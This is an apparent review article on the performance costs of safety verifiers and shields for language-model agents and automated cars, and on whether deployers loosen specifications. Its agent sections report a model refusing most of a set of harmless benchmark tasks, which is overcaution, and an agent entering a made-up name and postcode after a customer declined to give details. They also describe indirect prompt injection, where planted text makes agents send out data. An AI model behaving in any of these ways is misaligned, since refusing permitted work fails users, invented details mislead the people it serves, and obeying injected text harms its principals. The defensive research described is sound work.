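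In one retail episode without the checker, a customer declined to share personal details, so the agent tried the name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The tool accepted them and opened an account. Ordinary code could stop this by requiring every identifier to appear in an earlier message or tool result. Sah and colleagues proposed this check but did not test it.

They also report that agents rarely recovered after a block, but the evidence is limited. After a safety rejection, GPT-OSS-20B finished the task in 32% of 25 airline cases and in none of 3 retail cases. Across both supervised designs, episodes with a rejection but no software error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Difficult tasks probably lead to more rejections, so the rejections themselves may explain only part of that gap.

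In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that the case for a verifier tax rests on this one study. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model with exact rules and clear error messages can avoid much of the tax, but no experiment has separated the effect of the model from that of the checker.

### Planning before reading

Many agents read emails, web pages and files that a stranger may have written. In an indirect prompt injection, the stranger hides instructions in that text, such as "send the customer list to this address", and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. Checking tool calls one at a time may not help, because sending email is often part of the agent's job.

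CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the agent plan first. If a user asks it to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to Julie, one model sees only that request and writes a program to fetch the notes, have them summarised and send her the result. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools. The software running the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that would send private data to the wrong person. Text in the notes can influence the summary or determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new recipient or a new kind of action.

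The restriction also blocks harmless requests. If the notes contain "Julie is away, please copy in Omar", the agent can't copy him in unless its program already allowed for it. This loss is a specification cost if the rule bars all outside text from adding an action. It is a conservatism cost if the rule bars only attackers from adding one, because the system can't distinguish Omar's colleague from an attacker.

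The standard test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in office, banking, messaging and travel software, plus attacks hidden in the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluation of CaMeL found a comparatively modest loss of task success. Later teams that adapted CaMeL to compare it with their own systems found much larger losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, more than the other systems tested, but had much lower task success than the paper's own system.

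Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, ran four models on about half of AgentDojo's tasks:

| Model | No defence | ActGov | Adapted CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 86% | 71% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 88% | 76% | 20% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86% | 74% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 61% | 31% |

Part of CaMeL's loss here may come from the adaptation. Of the four models, GPT-4o mini performs worst without a defence but best with CaMeL, which would be odd if planning ability were the main limit. The planner also has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format, which AgentDojo doesn't supply. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results.

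ActGov, the system that Zhang and colleagues propose, lets the agent change its plan as it reads, and checks each call when the agent makes it. Before deployment, a solver searches for any case in which the rules would permit something they should forbid. At run time, a language model supplies some of the facts the rules use, such as whether a payment detail came from an untrusted email. The proof covers the rules but not the facts the model supplies. With this weaker guarantee, the agents lost 4 to 14 percentage points in task success, and no attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests.

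### Stronger models and teams of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In one test, a web agent fetched a page containing a hidden instruction, and the coordinating agent pasted the page into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the attacker's link. The researchers prevented this with multi-CaMeL, which carries instructions and outside data between agents in separate channels.

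The multi-CaMeL evaluation used MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tasks among several agents, and AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Each table cell gives task success with no defence, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo | AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% → 54% → 53% | 88% → 67% → 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% → 73% → 66% | 88% → 82% → 80% |
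| GPT-4.1 | 78% → 38% → 25% | 81% → 64% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% → 42% → 27% | 76% → 55% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% → 13% → 7% | 64% → 21% → 27% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 percentage points on MultiAgentDojo under multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 lost 21 and Fable 5 lost 16. Better planners tend to lose less because they foresee more of what a task may require. The trend is not perfectly regular, since Fable 5 lost 20 points on AssetOpsBench and GPT-5.5 lost only 8. Most margins of error are between ±6 and ±10 points.

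Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have refused them because they resemble a well-known test of attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91% to 84% under the restriction. These tasks may be easier than average, so the 7-point drop could understate the loss.

Most failures happened because the program was set before the agent had seen any data. Sometimes a tool's output showed that another step was needed, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, an agent requested one machine's records and got another's, and the program continued with the wrong data.

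The gain in security was small for the strongest models. Without a defence, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL cut the average success rate across all five models from 12.9% to zero. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, however, so these results may understate the security GPT-5.5 gains in return for its 21-point loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods succeeded against every frontier model tested.

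These figures may also understate how much performance a full deployment would lose. The researchers left CaMeL's data rules empty, so the tests measure the performance lost by planning first but not any loss from rules about who may receive which data. The current software can also miss some ways untrusted data influences a value, so its guarantee is weaker than the design's.

### Enforcing more of the same policy

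Hong and colleagues enforced only 23 of the 88 rules they generated for MedAgentBench. They had judged 34 enforceable, but one was already built into the benchmark and ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate much more of the same policy into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. A program checked the results for syntax errors and contradictions, and another language model judged whether they matched the original text. The researchers also copied some technical limits from Hong and colleagues' software. They then replayed recordings of the 300 runs that had already passed the 23 hand-coded rules.

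The fuller rule set blocked 167 of the 300 runs, or 55.7%. It blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. In the other 82 blocked runs, the agent only read records. Across all the replays, the two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before making a change.

A replay measures how much of the policy the rules cover. It can't show how many tasks an agent would fail, because a recorded agent can't respond to an error message, while a live one might ask for confirmation and continue. The results still give a rough range for the success rate. About 200 of the 300 original runs succeeded. If every blocked run had failed and nothing else had changed, between 33 and 133 successes would have remained, or 11% to 44%. If the agent had recovered every time, the rate would have stayed at 67%.

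Some blocks may also be mistakes. Hong and colleagues had set aside 31 of the 88 rules as out of scope, including some that made no sense with the available tools, and an automatic translation can be stricter than the original. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules can make an agent so much less useful that developers turn the protection off. Still, the comparison weakens any general claim that enforcement does not reduce performance, because Hong and colleagues' gain on MedAgentBench came from enforcing only about a quarter of the policy.

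### Agents without a fixed job

An airline can list what its booking agent must never do because the agent has one job and a few tools. Such a list is harder to write for a general-purpose agent, which might edit code and book holidays. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 55 of them for general-purpose agents. None of the 55 states checkable rules that apply to the agent across all its tasks. Thirty-eight give no safety instructions, and 14 give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" without saying what that means. These benchmarks can't measure how much performance an agent loses when it is restricted to provably safe actions, because they don't specify what would have to be proved.

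*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts general-purpose agents with phone apps. An app's developer can request a fixed list of permissions because the app does a fixed set of things. A general-purpose agent needs new permissions for each request, and a person or program has to derive them from ordinary language. Language models still make many mistakes at this, and a checker will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

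Reusing rules from another set of tasks can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. Zhang and colleagues also tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works and sometimes require it to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 77% of the tasks without a defence and 60% with rules developed on similar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, it completed only 10%, although no attack succeeded. The adapted CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models.

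Planning first is also harder when the agent controls a whole computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. If a planner had a 98% chance of handling each branch correctly and a task depended on all of them, it would get everything right 92% of the time with 4 branches but only 45% with 40. Real tasks don't use every branch, so the drop should be smaller, but a planner that does well on AgentDojo may still fail often on a desktop.

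## How can a specification be loosened while its proof still holds?

Deployers who find a shield too restrictive can improve the verifier, train the agent for longer, or change what the verifier has to prove. The proof behind a shield has the form "if these assumptions hold, the agent will meet this specification", so they can make it easier by weakening the specification or by assuming more. Either way, the shield permits more actions. The new proof can be as sound as the old one, but the guarantee rules out less harm or applies in fewer situations.

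Weakening the specification makes more actions count as safe, which lowers the specification cost. An extra assumption lowers the conservatism cost, but only if it is true. The verifier at the level crossing used a braking deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, so it did not let the car hold its speed 60 metres from the line. If the engineers assume 5 instead, the car may hold its speed for another second. On a dry road, where the brakes deliver 5, it can then stop exactly at the line. On a wet road, where they deliver 4, it crosses the line at 9 metres per second, even though every step of the proof was correct.

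### Counting only the harm that the agent causes

Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often weaken specifications to legal or passive safety, which don't count unavoidable violations caused by other agents. Legal safety requires a car to obey the traffic rules and not cause a collision, and passive safety requires a robot to be standing still if a collision happens.

Passive safety greatly reduces how far ahead a robot has to predict. A robot that can stop in half a second only has to avoid the area a person could reach in that time. For the pedestrian in the earlier example, that is about 3 square metres instead of the 314 for a five-second plan. But the person could still walk into the robot and get hurt without violating the robot's specification.

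Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that a car surrounded by others can't guarantee that none of them will hit it, and could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. To let the car drive in traffic, RSS instead guarantees legal safety, meaning that the car will never cause an accident, though it may still be in one. RSS also requires the car to avoid an accident that others cause, if it can do so without causing another. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

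That last result depends on how everyone else behaves, so a car could satisfy RSS and still crash often among careless drivers. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues object in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) that RSS mainly serves to rule out responsibility for a crash, not to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. For example, if a car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, RSS clears the car if it stopped accelerating as soon as the pedestrian became visible and then averaged a lower speed than the pedestrian until the collision.

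The definition of fault also has to match what people and courts would decide. *Implementing the RSS Model*, by Mobileye, where RSS originated, applies the rules to typical US pre-crash situations to show that people would judge those situations the same way. A specification must also copy the distinctions the law makes. In Germany, for example, drivers may generally trust adults on the pavement to obey traffic law, but not children.

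### Allowing more risk or checking less of the future

Under a probabilistic rule, engineers can raise the permitted chance of failure. The shadow price measures how much return this gains. The limit applies to every trip, so even a small limit can allow a large risk over many trips. If the limit rises from 0.1% to 1% and the delivery robot falls as often as the limit allows, the chance of at least one fall in 100 independent trips rises from about 10% to 63%.

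Engineers can also shorten the period that the proof covers. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes RSS and similar methods as guaranteeing that a car won't cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. Checking a shorter period takes less computation, and the shield permits more actions because it ignores later dangers. Suppose the shield at the level crossing checks only that the car won't pass the line within one second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop, but the shield lets it keep that speed until the line is less than 20 metres away.

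Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a shield with a short lookahead can let the agent reach a state where every action is dangerous. In the gravity-well task, shortening the lookahead increased both reward and crashes. A short lookahead does not create this danger if every plan must end in a state from which the agent can provably stay safe.

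### Adding slack

A shield can run out of certified actions, for example after a gust of wind stronger than its model allows. Engineers can keep it working by adding a slack variable, ξ, which is the amount by which an action may fall short of the safety condition. Take the car that must slow by at least 1.9 metres per second squared, and suppose the agent proposes not to brake at all. A projection shield with slack picks the deceleration u that minimises

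u² + Mξ, subject to u ≥ 1.9 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0,

where the weight M sets the penalty for falling short. If M is at least 3.8, the shield brakes at 1.9 and uses no slack, so the original guarantee holds here. If M is 2, it brakes at only 1. If the designer squares the slack in the penalty, the shield always uses some. With a weight of 10, it brakes at 1.73.

The slack variable ξ ensures that the shield can always find a solution, and it can make the agent's movements smoother. But with slack, the guarantee limits only the size of a violation, and only if the designer sets a maximum for ξ.

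When no action meets the risk limit, some probabilistic shields, including the tool by Pranger and Könighofer, allow the least risky ones. This lets the agent keep acting, but a shield with a 5% limit will allow an action with a 30% risk if no safer action is available.

### Enforcing only some of the rules

Engineers may also prove compliance only with the rules that are easy to check. Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 94% of the rules for the car's voice assistant and 82% of those for the airline agent, but only 60% of those for the medical-records agent. A proof for the medical agent would therefore leave out at least two fifths of its policy. Leaving rules out can preserve much of an agent's performance, since a fuller translation of the medical policy blocked more than half of the recorded runs.

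A team can also replace an uncheckable rule with a weaker one, as in the example of blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation". A replacement can instead be stricter than the original rule. For example, engineers could make a booking agent collect the customer's details before the trip's details by splitting it into two agents that run in sequence, though this requires a redesign.

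### How far behind should a car drive?

The RSS rule against hitting the car in front shows how much performance a change of assumptions can buy. Suppose the rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car may suddenly brake by up to b_front. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it might still accelerate by up to a, and then brakes by at least b_rear until it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the smallest safe gap is

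d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_rear) − v_f² / (2b_front),

or zero if this is negative.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one, so the gap is smallest either at the start or after both have stopped. The result extends to a whole journey by induction, provided the rear car responds this way whenever the gap becomes too small and continues until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

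Let both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a = 2 and b_front = 8. With a response time of 1 second and guaranteed braking of 4, the gap must be

30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 metres.

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and guaranteed braking of 6, it is

15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.25 ≈ 39 metres.

If each car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap, one lane carries 3,600 × 30 / (d + 5) cars an hour:

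| Response time | Own guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Front car's assumed maximum braking (m/s²) | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 | No limit | 159 m | 660 |
| 1 s | 4 | 8 | 103 m | 1,000 |
| 1 s | 4 | 5 | 69 m | 1,460 |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 8 | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 1 s | 6 | 8 | 60 m | 1,660 |
| 0.5 s | 6 | 8 | 39 m | 2,450 |

*Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues, 2023) cites lane capacities of just under 1,900 and about 2,200 vehicles an hour for two models of human driving. Compared with those figures, the cautious setting would roughly halve a motorway's capacity, while the loosest would increase it.

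The same proof covers every row. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the RSS argument for forward motion with a theorem prover. The proof uses symbols for response time, acceleration and braking and sets conditions on them, so engineers can insert new numbers that meet those conditions without proving anything again. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its values as suggestions that can change at any time.

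If the numbers are too optimistic, the theorem remains true but no longer describes the car. Suppose a car keeps the 39-metre gap but needs a full second to respond and brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. In the formula's worst case, it hits the front car at a relative speed of about 19 metres per second, or 70 kilometres per hour.

### Effects on traffic and travel time

Published studies also find that cautious assumptions slow traffic. *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim, 2022) reports that most simulation studies found RSS safe but harmful to traffic flow, because it overestimates the distance needed. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes a driving-simulator study that varied the RSS parameters. Assertive driving achieved the highest utility while staying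 within the safety limits.

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that current automated vehicles follow more closely than human drivers at medium and high speeds but leave longer gaps in slow, congested traffic, where extra capacity matters most. Looser parameters would help in slow traffic too, since at 5 metres per second the RSS formula gives about 1,160 cars an hour with the cautious setting and 1,960 with the loosest. Some improvements don't require shorter gaps. The study also finds that vehicles could amplify stop-and-go waves less, without losing capacity, if they responded better to changes in the leading car's speed.

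Human driving may be a poor guide to what is safe. Adjenughwure and colleagues compared human driving on real and simulated Dutch motorways with the safety thresholds of a standard driving model. The median share of driving time within those thresholds ranged from 38% to 90%, depending on braking ability. A shield designed to match human traffic flow might therefore have to permit gaps that are too short by the model's thresholds.

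Graubohm and colleagues measured the effect on travel time in a simulated narrow street with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour. Three parked recreational vehicles could each hide a pedestrian, and the car had to pass 33 centimetres from them.

| Assumptions about hidden pedestrians | Travel time | Average speed while passing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 16.8 s | 8.3 m/s |
| They walk at up to 1.6 m/s, and the car responds in 1 s and brakes at 6.5 m/s² | 29.1 s | 2.9 m/s |
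| They sprint, and the car responds very slowly on black ice | 76.0 s | 0.5 m/s |

Replacing the extreme assumptions with the moderate ones cut the delay from 59 seconds to 12, but the guarantee no longer covers a running child or an icy road. The car still slowed to less than walking pace at each parked vehicle. Wide-angle sensors on the front of the car, more space to the side or a ban on parking there could recover some of the lost time without weakening the guarantee.

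### New measurements or an easier task?

Raising the guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 may be justified. If the old figure allowed for worn tyres in heavy rain, and tests show that the fleet's new tyres deliver 6 in the same conditions, the change removes unnecessary caution. If the team chose 6 because the cars were holding up traffic, the proof still holds and traffic flow improves by the same amount, but nobody knows how often the brakes will fall short of 6.

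A specification can also replace a single worst-case value with a separate value for each condition the agent can measure. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) notes that people are unlikely to want a car that always keeps the following distance it would need on an icy hill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. A car that reliably tells these conditions apart can follow more closely on dry roads and still keep the longer gap on ice.

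Some measurements are too limited to support a new value. Certad and colleagues analysed nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 kilometres per hour. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was about 2 metres per second squared. They were demonstrating a method and don't propose this figure for motorways, where it would be dangerously low.

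Even on the same campus, the largest value seen is a weak limit. If future cases resemble the 328 recorded ones, each has a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding that value. A fleet that met 10,000 such cases a day would encounter harder braking about 30 times on average. Larger datasets would help. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project to set and validate parameters for safety metrics using existing records of US driving.

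### What developers have to disclose

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE issued a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. Its binding part lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in particular scenarios, according to IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving. Each assumption is a limit on a quantity such as speed or acceleration, as Certad and colleagues explain. When a car follows another vehicle, developers must consider at least a limit on how hard the vehicle in front might brake.

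The standard excludes perception errors and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. A companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), covers how to choose, update and validate the assumptions' numerical values. IEEE's summaries of the standard and the guide mention no duty to publish those values.

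The following-distance example shows how much this minimum can leave out. The 103-metre and 39-metre gaps both assume that the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². They differ only in the rear car's response time and braking, which are not assumptions about other road users. Shortening the gap from 103 to 39 metres therefore more than doubles lane flow without changing the assumption on IEEE's list for this scenario.

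*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the RSS parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to determine the parameter values. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should disclose their assumptions and that the public should debate which risks are acceptable. They criticise the lack of disclosure of the assumptions behind RSS's rule for hidden pedestrians.

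To tell a measured change from a convenient one, an outsider would need records that go well beyond the current parameter values:

- every version of the specification, with its assumptions, time horizon, permitted risk and any rules left out;
- the data behind each new value, including where and when the team collected it and which cases they excluded;
- the test for accepting a new value, written before the team saw its effect on performance;
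- every occasion on which an assumption failed in use, such as a front car braking harder than the limit;
- every use of slack, and every collision, including those the agent did not cause.

Dates are especially useful for judging why a value changed. The change was probably based on evidence if it followed a planned test, under a rule that could also have tightened the value, but probably a response to complaints if it followed complaints about slow cars and the tests were added later. The log of failed assumptions matters even when the original evidence was good, because roads, tyres and other drivers change. If front cars exceed the braking limit more often than the data predicted, the limit is too low and the cars need longer gaps.

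## Do performance costs push deployers to loosen specifications?

Few deployed agents have formal proofs of safety, so there is little direct evidence on whether deployers loosen the specifications those proofs cover. Most of the evidence comes from other hard limits, such as automatic emergency braking on a test car or a prompt that makes a coding agent wait for approval. Like a shield, these limits block some actions, which reduces performance, and the deployer can usually change them.

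Lost performance sometimes leads deployers to loosen specifications, and a few companies have said so openly. But deployers have also accepted lower performance for safety, and some failures that seem to result from loosened specifications had other causes.

### When loosening pays

Suppose a deployer can choose how much risk, d, its agent may take. R(d) is the best return the agent can earn with that much risk, and h is what each failure costs the deployer itself in damages, fines, repairs and lost customers. The deployer does best by maximising

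R(d) − hd.

The slope of R is the shadow price, so the deployer gains from loosening the specification as long as the shadow price is higher than h. Harm to other people affects the decision only if someone makes the deployer pay for it.

The delivery robot's shadow price was 300 per fall. Suppose each fall costs the company 200 on top of the lost fee, and costs an injured passer-by 400. The company gains 100 per permitted fall by letting the robot use the ledge, even though the total damage is 600, more than the 300 it earns. If a court makes the company compensate the passer-by, the company's cost per fall, h, rises from 200 to 600, and it keeps the rule.

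A conservative verifier gives deployers more reason to loosen a specification. When the robot's only certified route took 20 steps, the shadow price was 900, high enough that even a company that paid for all the harm would loosen the rule. If engineers improved the verifier so that it accepted the 14-step route, the shadow price would fall back to 300 and the same company would have no reason to loosen the rule.

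The deployer also has to know the risk, and early experience can be misleading. A slow route adds time to every trip, but a danger that causes one fall in 10,000 trips has only about a 10% chance of causing one in the first 1,000. A company that loosens its rule will therefore usually see better performance and no accidents at first, even if the change was unwise.

### Racing against rivals

Competition can increase the disadvantage of being cautious. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus s wins, and its s is the probability that no disaster follows. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures how much the teams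 mind losing to each other.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and all start at the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe by x. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (ne),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With four teams, three quarters do. If e is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also find that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's abilities.

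The formula suggests that better verification would help. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the equilibrium safety level would double, up to the maximum of 1. In a later model by Trager and co-authors, however, competitors can respond to a safety discovery by pushing for more performance, so the overall risk may not fall.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the Armstrong model, a single winner takes the prize, a disaster hurts every team equally, and nobody punishes a team for taking risks. By contrast, several robotaxi companies can share a market, and a crash mainly hurts the victim and the company responsible. Cutting safety can also slow a company down, as it did at Uber.

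### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes three safeguards that were weak or missing.

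When Uber's software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for a way around it. The human operator could take over during that second but got no alert. After the delay, the car braked hard if the maximum permitted braking could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms would have made the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

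In Tempe, the software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of the object. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, but then suppressed braking for one second. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23.

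Uber's explanation links the delay directly to performance. But the NTSB does not describe an earlier version without the delay, so Uber may have started with a weak limit rather than loosened a strict one.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's system was driving. In a simulation by Volvo that assumed perfect sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by Fortune (2018), Uber disabled it to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", which sounds like a performance cost. But in the final report, both Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems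 after the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should take priority. So at least part of the obstacle was the engineering work needed to run the safeguard, rather than lost performance.

The third missing safeguard was a second person in the car. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road while another used a laptop to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, explaining that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more test cars. This is a clear case of Uber removing a safeguard it had been using, and one of its reasons involved cost. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the lone operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. A colleague in the passenger seat might not have prevented this, since that person's main task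 was not to watch for hazards.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it had put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but the cars now had improved software and drove at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45. We therefore don't know how many false alarms removing the delay would have caused at the old speed with the old software.

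### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco were known for years for driving extremely cautiously. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that by late 2025 they had begun to change lanes in tunnels and compete for their turn at junctions. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which he said was "really necessary" for it to expand in such a busy city.

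Waymo's earlier caution put off at least one regular passenger, who avoided taking the cars downtown after hers sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She told Bindley that she now had no problem using them there.

Ludwick also argued that passive cars disrupt traffic, and that traffic rules can conflict. For example, a car must not cross a double yellow line or block the road. If a delivery truck has stopped in the lane, a car that treats both rules as absolute has no permitted action. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as a human driver would. This change might be a sensible correction. A rule that leaves a car stuck in traffic may also create dangers, for example if other drivers swerve around it.

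Assertive driving also brought complaints. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. A resident said they had heard about another that rolled through a stop, although Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. But the company also reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. The 91% figure can't show whether the assertive driving is as safe as the cautious driving it replaced, because the miles include both.

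This case has the plainest statement of motive of any here, from an executive who said Waymo needed the change in order to grow. It is less clear whether Waymo altered hard limits, such as the ban on crossing a double line, or mostly changed how the cars drive within the same limits.

### School buses and construction zones

In filings with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo gives other explanations for some of its later failures that look like results of the same push.

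From September 2025, some Waymos that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes determined that a car was in the bus's way and should move. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its fix stopped the cars from prioritizing keeping out of the way over the duty to stay still.

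The error shows how a goal that improves traffic flow can override a safety rule without anyone loosening the rule, since no one appears to have decided that cars should wait less for school buses. A shield that checked the school-bus rule separately would have blocked the move, provided it recognised the bus and its signals.

Recognition can also fail. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The investigation was still open when the NTSB published this account in March. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Texas authorities had asked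 Waymo to suspend service in school districts and that the company had declined. Waymo said its software fixes were sufficient. A suspension would have meant fewer rides, but there is no direct evidence that this was why Waymo declined.

The freeway incidents are also poor evidence of loosening. In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had either failed to recognise the zones or wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second explanation describes a conflict between two safety goals rather than between safety and speed.

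Waymo's return to the freeways is more relevant. It stopped all freeway driving on 19 May, began updating its software on 16 June and resumed on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a summary of the recall. That autumn, three more Waymos entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. Waymo was evidently too confident in its fix. It was losing freeway trips during the pause, which would have been a reason to hurry, but there is no statement in the recall documents that it hurried for this reason.

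### Coding agents and the "always allow" button

Users of coding agents can often loosen the limits themselves with one click. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. Fifteen asked the user to approve individual actions, and 16 let the user set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. These controls rely on human judgement rather than proof, but they interrupt the agent's work much as a shield does.

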